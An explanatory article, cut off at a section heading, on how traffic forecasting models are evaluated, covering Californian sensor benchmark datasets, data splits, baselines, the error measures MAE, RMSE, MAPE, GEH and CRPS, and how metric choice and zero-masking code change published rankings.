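# How traffic forecasting models are evaluated: error measures, held-out tests and the comparison of published results

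## What a traffic forecaster predicts and how it is tested

Short-term traffic forecasting means predicting speeds, vehicle counts or travel times on roads, usually from a few minutes to an hour ahead. Road authorities want these forecasts so they can act before a queue forms, and travellers want them to choose a route or a time to leave. Researchers publish many new forecasting models every year and nearly always rank them by their average error, lowest first, on past data that was not used to train them. The error is the difference between a model's forecast and what the road sensors later recorded.

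### What road sensors record

Most of the public data come from inductive loops, coils of wire under the pavement. A vehicle above the coil lowers its inductance, and a roadside electronics unit detects the change and registers that a vehicle is present (National Academies, *Leveraging Existing Traffic Signal Assets to Obtain Quality Traffic Counts*, 2025). These on-off signals directly give flow, the number of vehicles that pass in a given period, and occupancy, the share of that period during which a vehicle is over the loop.

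Speed is harder. Two loops a known distance apart can time a vehicle, but a single loop cannot, and its speeds are therefore estimates. Chen (2003), in *Freeway Performance Measurement System (PeMS)*, describes the Californian archive from which most of the public datasets come. Dividing occupancy by the average vehicle length gives the density of traffic, and dividing flow by density gives speed:

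speed = flow × average vehicle length ÷ occupancy

Suppose that 1,200 vehicles an hour pass over a loop and occupy it 10% of the time. With an average length of 25 feet, the formula gives about 57 miles per hour. If more trucks raise the average to 30 feet, the same flow and occupancy give about 68 miles per hour. The conventional method assumes a fixed length, but Coifman, in a report on California's traffic surveillance system, found that this assumption fails for many samples. The California Department of Transportation has since introduced new speed algorithms in version 14 of the archive and recomputed the historical speeds with them, according to its *Performance Measurement System (PeMS) Data Source*.

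Counts also contain errors. In stop-and-go traffic, a loop can register two closely spaced vehicles as one, so counts at signalised intersections are often accurate off-peak but too low at the peak. PeMS fills gaps in its record with estimates from neighbouring detectors. The "true value" in a forecasting test is therefore a sensor reading, or sometimes an estimate of one.

PeMS detectors report every 30 seconds. Researchers usually work with five-minute totals or averages, so each day has 288 time steps. *Supplemental Materials for Uninterrupted Flow Facilities*, from National Academies Press, lists the fields in a Bay Area freeway database. In that database, flow is the number of vehicles per five minutes over all lanes, and speed is an average in miles per hour, weighted by the flow in each lane.

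### The forecasting task

Li, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, set out the task in a form that many later papers kept. Let X(t) stand for the readings of all sensors at time step t. The model is a function that turns the last T′ sets of readings into forecasts of the next T:

[X(t − T′ + 1), …, X(t)] → [X(t + 1), …, X(t + T)]

The model usually takes in the last 12 readings from every sensor, recorded five minutes apart, and forecasts the next 12. At eight in the morning, it uses the readings from 7:05 to 8:00, often with the time of day as an extra input, to forecast those from 8:05 to 9:00. The 12 past steps are its input window. A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it is, so step 3 has a horizon of 15 minutes and step 12 has a horizon of an hour. For a network of 207 sensors, each run produces 2,484 numbers. The window then moves forward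 five minutes and the model runs again.

### From single roads to shared datasets

Early traffic forecasting models each covered a single location. Manibardo, Laña and Del Ser (2020), in *Deep Learning for Road Traffic Forecasting*, trace the field to statistical models such as ARIMA, which forecasts a series from a weighted sum of its own recent values and recent errors. Researchers were slow to add data from other roads. Ermagun and Levinson (2016), in *Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting*, reviewed 130 studies that used information from neighbouring roads. They date the idea to 1984, when Okutani and Stephanedes improved their flow forecasts for one road by adding readings from the roads that feed it. Twenty years later, Kamarianakis and Prastacos applied a space-time version of ARIMA to 25 road links in Athens, with a matrix of weights to represent the influence of each neighbour.

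These studies were nearly impossible to compare because an error of a given size meant something different in each. One team forecast flow on three urban links in China in five-minute steps, another forecast hourly flow on nine Canadian highway links, and a third forecast travel times on two links in Finland. Manibardo and colleagues note that few methods could forecast many locations at once, partly because open data for whole networks were scarce.

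Neural networks became the dominant forecasting method during the 2010s, and researchers began sharing datasets in the same period. Li and colleagues assembled two speed datasets, METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, to test their model. Song and colleagues released four flow datasets in 2020. Any laboratory could then test a new model on the same roads and months as its rivals, and could copy the rivals' published errors instead of running their models. Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026) call these six datasets "de facto standard benchmarks" in *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*.

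| Dataset | Place (all in California) | Sensors | Period | Quantity usually forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Los Angeles County | 207 | 1 March – 27 June 2012 | Speed |
| PEMS-BAY | San Francisco Bay Area | 325 | 1 January – 30 June 2017 | Speed |
| PEMS03 | Caltrans District 3 (Sacramento area) | 358 | 1 September – 30 November 2018 | Flow |
| PEMS04 | Caltrans District 4 (Bay Area) | 307 | 1 January – 28 February 2018 | Flow |
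| PEMS07 | Caltrans District 7 (Los Angeles area) | 883 | 1 May – 6 August 2017 | Flow |
| PEMS08 | Caltrans District 8 (San Bernardino area) | 170 | 1 July – 31 August 2016 | Flow |
| LargeST | Whole state | 8,600 | 1 January 2017 – 31 December 2021 | Flow |

The dates come from *LargeST* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) and match the number of time steps in each file. The dates in some other papers are less reliable. Li and colleagues describe PEMS-BAY as six months of data but give its end date as 31 May. *Graph-based Multi-ODE Neural Networks for Spatio-Temporal Traffic Forecasting* (2023) gives the end date of PEMS07 as the end of August, although the file holds only 98 days.

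The datasets are samples of much larger systems. According to *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2025), PEMS04 was drawn from 3,848 monitoring stations, and the file that researchers use has 307. Each dataset also comes with a graph, a list of which sensors are linked. Li and colleagues gave each pair of sensors the weight exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance by road and σ the standard deviation of the distances, and set the weights of distant pairs to zero. The graphs differ considerably in density. METR-LA has 1,515 links among 207 sensors, while PEMS07 has 865 among 883.

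All six older datasets come from California, and none covers more than about half a year. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) warns that a field which compares almost everything on two or three sensor networks may end up tuning its models to those networks. Liu and colleagues built LargeST to provide more sensors over a longer period, but it too is confined to California. It has three regional subsets: Greater Los Angeles with 3,834 sensors, the Greater Bay Area with 2,352 and San Diego with 716. Half of the twelve methods they tried on the full dataset ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics processor, which probably helps explain why the small datasets remain in use.

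### Training, validation and test sets

Before training, researchers divide a dataset into three parts. They fit the model's parameters on the training set. They use the validation set to choose settings, such as the size of the network, and to decide when to stop training. They compute the published error on the test set, which should not influence training or the choice of settings.

Researchers usually split METR-LA and PEMS-BAY into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and the four flow datasets into 60%, 20% and 20%. Both splits are chronological, so the test data come last. Other splits exist and can change the result. The test periods are short, covering about 24 days of June 2012 for METR-LA and about 12 days of February 2018 for PEMS04.

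The number of test cases is large because a new window starts every five minutes. METR-LA's 34,272 time steps yield 34,249 windows of 24 steps each, and about 6,850 of these are in the test set. With 207 sensors, that makes about 1.4 million forecasts at each horizon, minus any for which the sensor reading is missing. But consecutive windows share most of their readings, so these forecasts amount to far fewer than 1.4 million independent trials.

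### Two naive forecasts and a graph neural network

An average error means little without a baseline to compare it with. One baseline is persistence, which forecasts that the latest reading will continue unchanged. It works well a few minutes ahead and then gets steadily worse. Liu and colleagues, who call it "Historical Last", found that its mean absolute error (MAE, the average size of the errors) on the flows of the San Diego subset was 33.6 at 45 minutes, 57.8 at 90 minutes and 101.7 at three hours. The error of Li and colleagues' neural network rose only from 17.1 to 27.0 over the same range.

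The historical average method ignores the latest readings and predicts that traffic will equal its past average for that time of day and day of the week. In Li and colleagues' version, one of several in use, the forecast for a Wednesday is the average of the last four Wednesdays. The method's error is the same at every horizon because the forecast does not depend on how far ahead it is made. A model that uses recent data should easily beat it at 15 minutes but may have difficulty beating it at an hour.

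A graph neural network treats the sensors as linked points and forecasts traffic at each one from recent readings at that sensor and its neighbours. It can therefore account for a slowdown further along the road before the queue reaches the sensor, which a model using only that sensor's past readings cannot do.

### Reading a row of results

Li and colleagues tested their graph neural network, DCRNN, on METR-LA and reported three error measures at each of three horizons, as speed forecasting papers still do. The measures are the mean absolute error (MAE), the root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large errors more weight, and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each error by the true value.

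| Model | MAE: 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | RMSE: 15 min | 30 min | 60 min | MAPE: 15 min | 30 min | 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 4.16 | 4.16 | 4.16 | 7.80 | 7.80 | 7.80 | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| ARIMA | 3.99 | 5.15 | 6.90 | 8.21 | 10.45 | 13.23 | 9.6% | 12.7% | 17.4% |
| DCRNN | 2.77 | 3.15 | 3.60 | 5.38 | 6.45 | 7.59 | 7.3% | 8.8% | 10.5% |

DCRNN's speed forecasts for 15 minutes ahead were wrong by 2.77 miles per hour on average, over all sensors and all hours of the test period, including quiet nights. For an hour ahead, the average error was 3.60 miles per hour. The RMSE is about twice the MAE throughout, which suggests many small errors and a smaller number of large ones. The size of DCRNN's lead over the historical average at an hour depends on the measure. Its error is 13% lower by MAE, 19% lower by MAPE and less than 3% lower by RMSE.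 ARIMA has a lower error than the historical average on two of the three measures at 15 minutes, but a higher error on all three at an hour.

Differences between newer models are often much smaller than the gap between DCRNN and ARIMA. Graph WaveNet, a graph neural network from 2019, appears in later tables with an MAE of 2.69, 3.07 and 3.53 at the same three horizons, so its error at an hour is only 0.07 miles per hour lower than DCRNN's. *ST-GFM* (2026) reports an error 12.2% below Graph WaveNet's at an hour, or about 3.10. By these figures, the error at an hour has fallen by half a mile per hour in nine years. When differences are this small, seemingly minor details of the test can change how the models rank.

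Readers need to know the dataset and the unit before they can interpret an error figure. Martin and colleagues list Graph WaveNet with an MAE of 3.03 on METR-LA and 18.80 on PEMS04. The first error is measured in speed and the second in number of vehicles, so the smaller figure does not show that the model is more accurate on METR-LA.

Papers also differ in how they define and report the horizon. Martin and colleagues' table lists an error of 3.03 for DCRNN on METR-LA, which matches no figure in the row above because it is an average over all 12 steps. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a step lasts 15 minutes, so "horizon 12" means three hours. *GAS-PFN* (2026) reports errors cumulatively, so its 60-minute figure covers every step up to the hour. It also reports mean squared error rather than its root, and trains on 70% of every dataset, including the flow datasets for which 60% is customary.

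A reader also needs to know who ran the model. *ST-GFM* compares its own runs, averaged over several random starting points, with numbers from other publications. This is common but risky. In *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected the errors that different papers had reported for Graph WaveNet on PEMS04, all with 12 input steps and 12 predicted steps. The MAE ranged from 19.36 to 28.15, and their own run gave 18.80. A new model with an MAE of 22 would therefore seem much better than Graph WaveNet if compared with the highest figure, but worse if compared with the lowest.

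*Spectral Adaptive Graph Transformer for Efficient and Scalable Traffic Forecasting* (2026) attributes the difficulty of comparing published results to inconsistent data preparation, splits and metric definitions. The study therefore ran every model on identical inputs and computed all errors with the same code.

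## What each error measure rewards

Even when every model runs on the same data with the same code, the ranking can depend on the error measure, because different measures are minimized by different forecasts. When a road might either flow freely or jam, the speed forecast with the lowest expected error in miles per hour can be three times as high as the one with the lowest expected percentage error.

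### Six formulas

Let y be the true value, f the forecast and a = |f − y| the absolute error. The sum Σ is over all n forecasts in a test.

| Measure | Formula | Forecast that minimises it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Σa ÷ n | Median |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | √(Σa² ÷ n) | Mean |
| Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) | 100% × Σ(a ÷ y) ÷ n | A median weighted towards low outcomes |
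| Weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) | 100% × Σa ÷ Σy | Median |
| Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) | 100% × Σ[2a ÷ (f + y)] ÷ n | No simple general rule |
| Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) | MAE ÷ Q | Median |

Q is the MAE of one-step persistence on the training data.

In the MAE, one error of ten miles per hour counts as much as ten errors of one mile per hour. The RMSE gives more weight to the single large error because it squares errors before averaging them. The textbook chapter *Error measures* has an example with ten forecasts, each wrong by 1. If one of those errors grows to 9, the MAE rises from 1 to 1.8 and the RMSE from 1 to 3.

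MAPE counts the same miss as a larger error when the true value is low. A forecast of 50 mph for a road that slows to 40 has a 25% error, while a forecast of 40 for a road that stays at 50 has a 20% error. MAPE is undefined when the true value is zero, and traffic papers usually leave such readings out.

WAPE divides the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the true values. This equals the MAE divided by the average true value, so the two measures rank models in the same order on the same test data. Unlike the MAE, WAPE lets readers compare errors on busy roads with errors on quiet ones.

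Symmetric MAPE divides the absolute error by the average of the forecast and the true value. Unlike with MAPE, swapping the two doesn't change the result, but a forecast that is too low still gets a larger error than one that is too high by the same amount. If the true value is 10, a forecast of 9 scores 10.5% and a forecast of 11 scores 9.5%. When the true value is zero, every forecast above zero scores 200%, whether it is 1 vehicle or 1,000.

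Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the MASE after showing that many common measures can be infinite or undefined on ordinary data. Their examples included monthly stock returns and sales of a lubricant, both of which contain exact zeros. A MASE of 2 means that the model's errors are on average twice as large as those of one-step persistence on the training data. With five-minute readings, the persistence error is the average size of the change from one reading to the next. If a sensor's speed changes by 2 mph on average between readings and a model's MAE an hour ahead is 3.6 mph, the MASE is 1.8. The model may still be more accurate than persistence an hour ahead, because the 2 mph is persistence's error over only five minutes.

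The MASE divides each sensor's errors by that sensor's own scaling factor, Q, so averaging it over a network stops the busiest sensors from dominating. The average can therefore rank models differently from the MAE computed over all sensors.

### The forecast that minimises each measure

Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that the speed on a road in an hour's time will be 60 mph, and a 0.3 probability that a queue will reduce it to 20 mph. A forecaster knows these probabilities but has to give a single number. Three candidates are 60, the more likely speed; 48, the mean; and 20, the speed in the queue. Over many such hours, they would score as follows.

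| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | **12.0 mph** | 21.9 mph | 60.0% |
| 48 mph | 16.8 mph | **18.3 mph** | 56.0% |
| 20 mph | 28.0 mph | 33.5 mph | **46.7%** |

Each forecast wins on one measure, although all three come from the same knowledge of the road.

Mean absolute error (MAE) rewards forecasting the median. Suppose traffic moves at 60 mph in 70% of hours and at 20 mph in the other 30%. Raising the forecast by 1 mph, anywhere between 20 and 60, reduces the error by 1 mph in 70% of hours and increases it by 1 mph in the rest, so the MAE falls until the forecast reaches 60. In general, moving the forecast towards the side with more than half of the probability lowers the MAE until the forecast reaches the median.

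For squared errors, the expected value splits into two parts:

expected squared error = variance of the outcome + (forecast − mean)²

The forecaster cannot change the variance, which is 336 here, but can remove the rest of the mean squared error by forecasting the mean. The RMSE is then √336, or 18.3 mph. A forecast of 60 mph is 12 mph from the mean, which adds 12², or 144, to the mean squared error and raises the RMSE to √480, or 21.9 mph.

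Suppose there is a 70% chance that traffic will move at 60 mph and a 30% chance of a queue moving at 20 mph. With the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), each mile per hour of error adds 1.67 percentage points if the true speed is 60 mph and 5 points if it is 20 mph. Lowering a forecast between these speeds by 1 mph therefore adds 0.7 × 1.67 = 1.17 points to the expected error and removes 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, so the best forecast is 20 mph. This is true for MAPE whenever the chance of a queue exceeds 25%, but for the mean absolute error (MAE) only when it exceeds 50%.

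Gneiting (2009) gives the general rule in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. The forecast that minimises expected percentage error is the median of a changed distribution, in which each outcome's probability is divided by the outcome itself and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Gneiting calls this the (−1)-median. In the example, the weights 0.7 ÷ 60 and 0.3 ÷ 20 rescale to 44% for 60 mph and 56% for 20 mph, so the forecast that minimises expected percentage error is 20 mph.

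A simulation in the same paper shows that a mismatch between forecast and error measure can make a constant forecast score better than a well-informed one. Gneiting generated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. The "statistician" knew the process that produced the data and forecast the true mean each day. The "optimist" always forecast 5 and the "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest mean squared error, 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61. But the pessimist had a slightly lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, and a percentage error about eighteen times lower. The asset's median was less than half its mean, so the mean was the wrong forecast for minimising absolute error. When Gneiting had a forecaster with the same knowledge give the median, the mean absolute error fell to 0.86.

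*Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (Kolassa, 2020) makes the same argument about forecasting competitions. A later commentary, *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), applies it to a gamma distribution, which has a long tail of high values. The best forecast is 2 (the mean) for squared error, 1.678 for MAE and 0.693 for MAPE, so a forecaster who wanted a low MAPE would forecast about a third of the mean.

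The commentary also shows that the best forecasts of individual quantities may not add up to the best forecast of their total. For two independent quantities with this distribution, the MAPE-optimal forecasts add up to 1.386, but the MAPE-optimal forecast of their total is 2.674. For the MAE, the figures are 3.356 and 3.672. Only the means always add up to the mean of the total. A route's travel time is the sum of the times on its links, and the flow into a junction is the sum of the flows on its approaches, so an engineer who adds up forecasts from models tuned for MAPE will probably get a total that is much too low.

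One forecast can do well on both MAE and RMSE when the possible outcomes lie evenly around one value, as on an empty freeway at night, because the mean and median are then the same. The two measures favour different forecasts when a queue may or may not form, which is when road users most need a forecast. They can also differ when counts are very small. According to *Error measures*, if counts follow a Poisson distribution (the usual model for random arrivals) with a mean of 0.6, the forecast with the lowest MAE is zero. A model for a quiet ramp could therefore minimise its MAE by always forecasting zero.

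### Reversals in published results

In *Spectral Adaptive Graph Transformer for Efficient and Scalable Traffic Forecasting*, Ghaffari, Pirttikangas and Gilman compared their model with eight others on METR-LA, PEMS-BAY, three of the Californian flow datasets and EXPY-TKY, which holds speeds at 1,843 points on Tokyo's expressways. The usual 12 forecast steps cover an hour in California but two hours in Tokyo, where each step lasts ten minutes. They split the data chronologically in the customary proportions, trained each model three times with different seeds and averaged the errors over all 12 steps. They trained each model at the learning rate its designers had published, because a single rate for all would have put some models at a disadvantage.

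Two of the models were STGCN, an early graph neural network, and PDFormer, a later model that uses attention, a way of learning which other sensors matter for each forecast. These are their average errors on the flow datasets:

| Dataset | Model | MAE | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS04 | STGCN | 20.36 | 32.16 | 14.26% |
| PEMS04 | PDFormer | **18.23** | **29.85** | **12.45%** |
| PEMS07 | STGCN | 23.54 | 36.71 | **10.48%** |
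| PEMS07 | PDFormer | **22.96** | **35.08** | 14.71% |
| PEMS08 | STGCN | 16.66 | 25.85 | **11.15%** |
| PEMS08 | PDFormer | **15.27** | **23.99** | 14.94% |

PDFormer beats STGCN on every measure on PEMS04. On PEMS07 its RMSE is lower and its MAE slightly lower, but its MAPE is 40% higher, so it must make larger errors at low flows, where each vehicle of error adds most to the percentage. Seed variation is unlikely to explain the MAPE gap on PEMS07, which is about six times the standard deviation between runs. PDFormer's MAPE is also higher on PEMS08, but that result is less certain because its MAPE there varied a lot from run to run.

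MAE and RMSE can also rank models differently. On PEMS04, TESTAM had the second-lowest MAE of the nine models but the sixth-lowest RMSE. STAEformer, another attention model, had a higher MAE than TESTAM (19.13 against 18.73) but a lower RMSE (30.67 against 31.45). TESTAM's errors were therefore smaller on average, but its large errors were larger or more frequent.

The gap can be far wider when true values are close to zero. Ehlers (2019), in *Traffic Queue Length and Pressure Estimation for Road Networks*, used detector data to estimate the current length of queues at simulated traffic lights. This is not forecasting, but the measures work in the same way. On one lane, a neural network had a lower MAE than a conventional method based on traffic shockwaves (15.0 metres against 67.1) but a higher MAPE (190.9% against 53.4%). Ehlers traced the high MAPE to a moment early in the simulation when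 there was almost no queue and the network estimated about 20 metres. If the true queue is 1 metre long, an estimate of 20 metres is 1,900% out. For the number of vehicles on another lane, the network's average error was only 1.9 vehicles, but its MAPE was about 61 million percent.

*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large study of general forecasting methods, found that the choice of measure made only small differences to the methods' average ranks. The traffic results are partly consistent with this. If a composite of several pretrained models is excluded, one model in Ghaffari and colleagues' comparison ranked first on all three measures on every dataset, although it tied for first by MAE on METR-LA. The order of the lower-ranked models varied with the measure.

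The choice of error measure can change which model ranks first. *A comparative study of deep learning and ensemble learning* (2025) forecast hourly flows up to 30 days ahead at three sites in Melbourne and three in California. At four of the six sites, one model was best on all four measures in the study. At one of the Californian sites, the best model depended on the measure. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, had the lowest MAE (231.8 vehicles per hour) and RMSE (343.1). A recurrent neural network that also received calendar data had an MAE of 235.2 and an RMSE of 388.9. But its percentage error was 8.6%, compared with 10.6% for XGBoost, even though the study counted only hours with more than 100 vehicles.

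### Why percentages look small for speed and large for low flows

Freeway speeds stay within a narrow range for most of the day and seldom get close to zero. If traffic is moving at 65 mph, an error of 2 mph is 3%. Flow varies far more. A detector may count 400 vehicles in five minutes at the peak and 10 in the middle of the night. An error of 20 vehicles at the peak is 5%, and an error of 5 vehicles at night is 50%. The night-time error therefore adds ten times as much to the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), although few road authorities would care about it as much as the error at the peak.

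The results of Ghaffari and colleagues fit this pattern in California, where MAPE was between 3.5% and 4.5% for speed on PEMS-BAY and between 12% and 16% for flow on PEMS04. Tokyo is an exception. On EXPY-TKY, the best model had an MAE of 6.72 and a MAPE of 30.9%, and the worst had a MAPE of 38%. An error of 6.72 is about 31% of 22, which is far below normal expressway speed in either miles or kilometres per hour, so much of the percentage must come from very slow readings. MAPE for speed is low when traffic mostly flows freely, and it rises when slow readings are common.

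MAPE remains popular because a percentage is easy to understand. Gneiting lists three surveys of businesses, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used it. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) says that papers at leading machine-learning conferences regularly use MAPE on data for which it is clearly inadequate, apparently because researchers consider it a general-purpose measure. One remedy is to leave out low flows, as the Melbourne and California study did with its threshold of 100 vehicles per hour. This removes the largest percentage errors but leaves forecasts for quiet hours untested. WAPE includes those hours but gives them little weight.

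### The GEH statistic

Traffic engineers often use a different measure for flows, which takes its name from its inventor, Geoffrey E. Havers. For a modelled hourly flow M and an observed hourly flow C,

GEH = √(2(M − C)² ÷ (M + C))

The GEH statistic is the absolute error divided by the square root of the average of the modelled and counted flows. It therefore gives low flows more weight than MAE does, but less than MAPE does. *Data-driven transport modelling without overfit* (2026) prefers GEH to a simple RMSE because daily flows within one country range from about 1,000 to 100,000 vehicles, so errors on the busiest roads would dominate the RMSE.

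Engineers mainly use GEH to check planning models, which simulate traffic over a whole network so that a government can assess a new road. The British government's guidance, *TAG Unit M3.1 Highway Assignment Modelling*, recommends a GEH below 5 for more than 85% of flows. It also gives fixed tolerances and accepts a flow that meets either test. The two tests allow roughly similar errors on busy roads but differ on quiet ones:

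| Observed flow (vehicles per hour) | Largest over-forecast with a GEH of 5 | Fixed tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 57 (57%) | 100 |
| 1,000 | about 164 (16%) | 150 |
| 4,000 | about 322 (8%) | 400 |

The main risk in using GEH for short-term forecasts is overlooking the length of the counting period. For a given percentage error, GEH grows with the square root of the flow, so the threshold of 5 applies only to hourly figures. Suppose a model forecasts 150 vehicles in five minutes and the detector counts 100. GEH is 4.5, which looks acceptable even though the forecast is 50% too high. Converted to hourly rates, the flows are 1,800 and 1,200, and GEH is 15.5. Some Australian practice treats anything above 10 as unacceptable, according to *A comparative study of deep learning and ensemble learning*.

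Averaging over longer periods hides other faults. *An alternative to origin-destination matrix adjustment* (2026) compared a simulation with 2,371 Swiss daily counts, dividing each count by 24 to get an hourly flow. The paper notes that GEH values calculated from these averages give no information about the fit during peak hours. The pass rate also ignores the size of each failure, so a GEH of 6 counts the same as a GEH of 60. The British guidance warns engineers not to treat its thresholds as proof of quality. Meeting them doesn't guarantee that a model suits a particular purpose, and a model that misses them may still be usable.

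### Scores for probabilistic forecasts

In the queue example, any single-number forecast omits the most useful fact, the 30% chance of a jam. A probabilistic forecast includes it, as an interval, a set of quantiles or a full distribution.

An 80% prediction interval should contain the true value about 80% of the time. Its coverage is the share of true values that fall inside it. *Error measures* describes a test for whether a shortfall in coverage is larger than chance would explain. If 95% intervals contain 90 out of 100 true values, the test statistic is 5.26, above the usual threshold of 3.84, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The test assumes independent cases, but overlapping five-minute traffic windows are not independent.

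Coverage alone is easy to game. A forecaster who gave an enormous interval four times out of five and a tiny one the fifth time would reach 80% coverage without providing any useful information. Average coverage can also hide intervals that are too wide at night and too narrow at the peak. The interval score discourages gaming by adding the width of the interval to a penalty for misses. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the true value falls outside it.

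The pinball loss scores a forecast of a single quantile. At level q, each unit by which the true value exceeds the forecast adds q to the loss, and each unit by which it falls short adds 1 − q. For example, a traveller who accepts being late for one flight in twenty needs the 95% quantile of the travel time. At that level, the loss weights each minute of travel beyond the forecast 19 times as heavily as each spare minute. At the 50% quantile, errors in both directions count equally, and the pinball loss is half the absolute error.

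To score a full distribution, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(x) is the forecast probability that the speed will be x or lower, and y is the true speed, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

where 1[x ≥ y] equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The score is lower when the forecast puts more probability close to what happened. Its unit is that of the data, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error, so it can stand next to an MAE.

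In the queue example, a forecaster who states the true odds has a CRPS of 3.6 mph when traffic flows freely and 19.6 mph when it jams. The average is 8.4 mph, compared with 12 mph for the best single number. The average worsens to 10.0 mph if the forecaster is overconfident and puts the chance of a jam at only 10%, or puts it too high at 50%. The CRPS is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. MAE, RMSE and MAPE cannot reward accurate probabilities because they are calculated from a single predicted number.

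### Several measures or one

*Error measures* supports looking at several measures, as most traffic papers do, because they capture different things and none is best for every purpose. Disagreement between measures can also be informative. For example, PDFormer's MAPE on PEMS07 reveals a weakness in light traffic that its MAE does not show. Using several measures also helps because researchers seldom know what every reader will use the forecasts for.

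Gneiting argues that evaluating forecasts is meaningful only if forecasters know the error measure beforehand, or know which property of the distribution to forecast, such as the mean or a quantile. Otherwise a forecaster may score badly despite correctly forecasting a different property. This problem arises routinely with neural networks, which are trained to minimise one error measure and then tested on others. Ghaffari and colleagues trained their own model on absolute error for speeds. For flows they used the Huber loss, which squares small errors and treats large ones much like absolute errors. They also reported RMSE and MAPE, although the model was not trained to produce the forecasts that minimise those measures.

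Reporting many measures also gives authors more chances to find one on which their model performs best. Three measures at three horizons give nine results for each dataset, and authors can emphasise the favourable ones. Choosing the main measure before the test prevents this, and the other measures can still help diagnose faults.

The right main measure depends on the use. RMSE suits an engineer who adds up flows or travel times, because it rewards forecasts of the mean, and the mean of a total is the sum of the means. MAE suits someone who wants a typical error and can tolerate a few large ones. A traveller with a flight to catch needs a high quantile of travel time, so the pinball loss is the suitable measure. MAPE is hard to justify for flows unless a given percentage error matters as much at three in the morning as at the peak.

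Even a well-chosen error measure does not directly measure how well a forecast supports the decisions based on it. In the example, the forecast of 60 mph has the lowest MAE, but it would give no warning to a road authority that wants to alert drivers to queues. If two models lead to the same signal timings, the difference in their errors has no practical effect. *Error measures* therefore suggests simulating the decisions as well as scoring the forecasts. For traffic, that would mean running the signals or warnings on each model's output and measuring the delay to drivers.

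## Why the same metric name can mean different calculations

Two teams can run the same model on the same data, get identical forecasts and still publish different errors under the name MAE. MAE is the average of the absolute errors, but each team still has to choose which readings to include, how to group the errors before averaging, and which unit to use. Teams make these choices in their code, and many papers mention them briefly or not at all.

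Shao and colleagues examined existing code to find out why the same model scored so differently from paper to paper, and named three sources of unfairness: data processing, training configurations and evaluation implementation. In data processing, most teams subtract the mean from each reading and divide by the standard deviation, but a few rescale the data to a fixed range. In training, most teams leave abnormal values out of the error the model learns to minimise, while some include them and tend to get a worse model. In evaluation, programs differ in how they treat outliers and how they combine batches, the groups of test cases a computer processes together. Unlike data processing and training, which affect the forecasts themselves, evaluation code changes the score even when the forecasts are the same.

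### Masking zeros

The public traffic files usually record a missing reading as zero. Most evaluation code therefore masks zeros, leaving them out of the average. Zuo, Zeitouni and colleagues (2022) found in *Graph Convolutional Networks for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Values* that 8.11% of the readings in METR-LA are zeros, or about 575,000 out of 7.1 million.

Suppose that a model's MAE is 3 mph on the valid readings, that it forecasts 55 mph wherever the file has a zero, and that the test set has the same share of zeros as the whole file. Three plausible programs would give three different results:

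| Treatment of zeros | Calculation | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 3 | 3.0 mph |
| Count them as true speeds | 0.919 × 3 + 0.081 × 55 | 7.2 mph |
| Set their errors to zero, but still divide by all readings | 0.919 × 3 | 2.8 mph |

RMSE suffers more. If it is 6 mph on the valid readings, counting the zeros raises it to 16.7 mph.

Counting zeros can also reverse a ranking. Outages often last for hours, so a model can learn to forecast more zeros after a sensor has just reported them. Suppose a second model has an MAE of 3.5 mph on valid readings but correctly forecasts zero for 80% of the missing ones. With masking, it ranks below the first model, whose MAE is 3.0 mph, but without masking it ranks above it, with 4.1 mph against 7.2, because it forecasts the outages better.

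A printed formula seldom shows how a team handled zeros. Zuo and colleagues, like Liang, Cui and colleagues (2025) in *STGAtt*, print the standard formulas, which include every reading, but explain in the text that they mask zeros. In some datasets the choice hardly matters. *Network-wide Multi-step Traffic Volume Prediction using Graph Convolutional Gated Recurrent Neural Network* (2021) excludes zero volumes from all three of its measures, but zeros make up only 0.008% of its hourly test data and 0.03% of its 15-minute data. Even if the model were wrong by 100 vehicles at every zero, including them would add at most 0.03 vehicles to the MAE.

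Masking normally applies to the values a model has to forecast, not to its input. According to Zuo and colleagues, DCRNN, Graph WaveNet and four other well-known models treat zeros in the input as real values. If a sensor fails at 7:40 and recovers at 8:10, these models treat the zeros in between as stationary traffic, and their forecasts from 8:10 onwards still count towards their error.

The masking code can cause faults. *Spectral Adaptive Graph Transformer for Efficient and Scalable Traffic Forecasting* reports that TESTAM's released code could divide by zero during training and produce "not a number", the computer's marker for an undefined result. The masked error function turned this marker into zero, the best possible error, so the program could save a broken model as the best one so far. Ghaffari and colleagues, who found the problem while re-running TESTAM, added safeguards without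 changing the method.

### What a zero can mean

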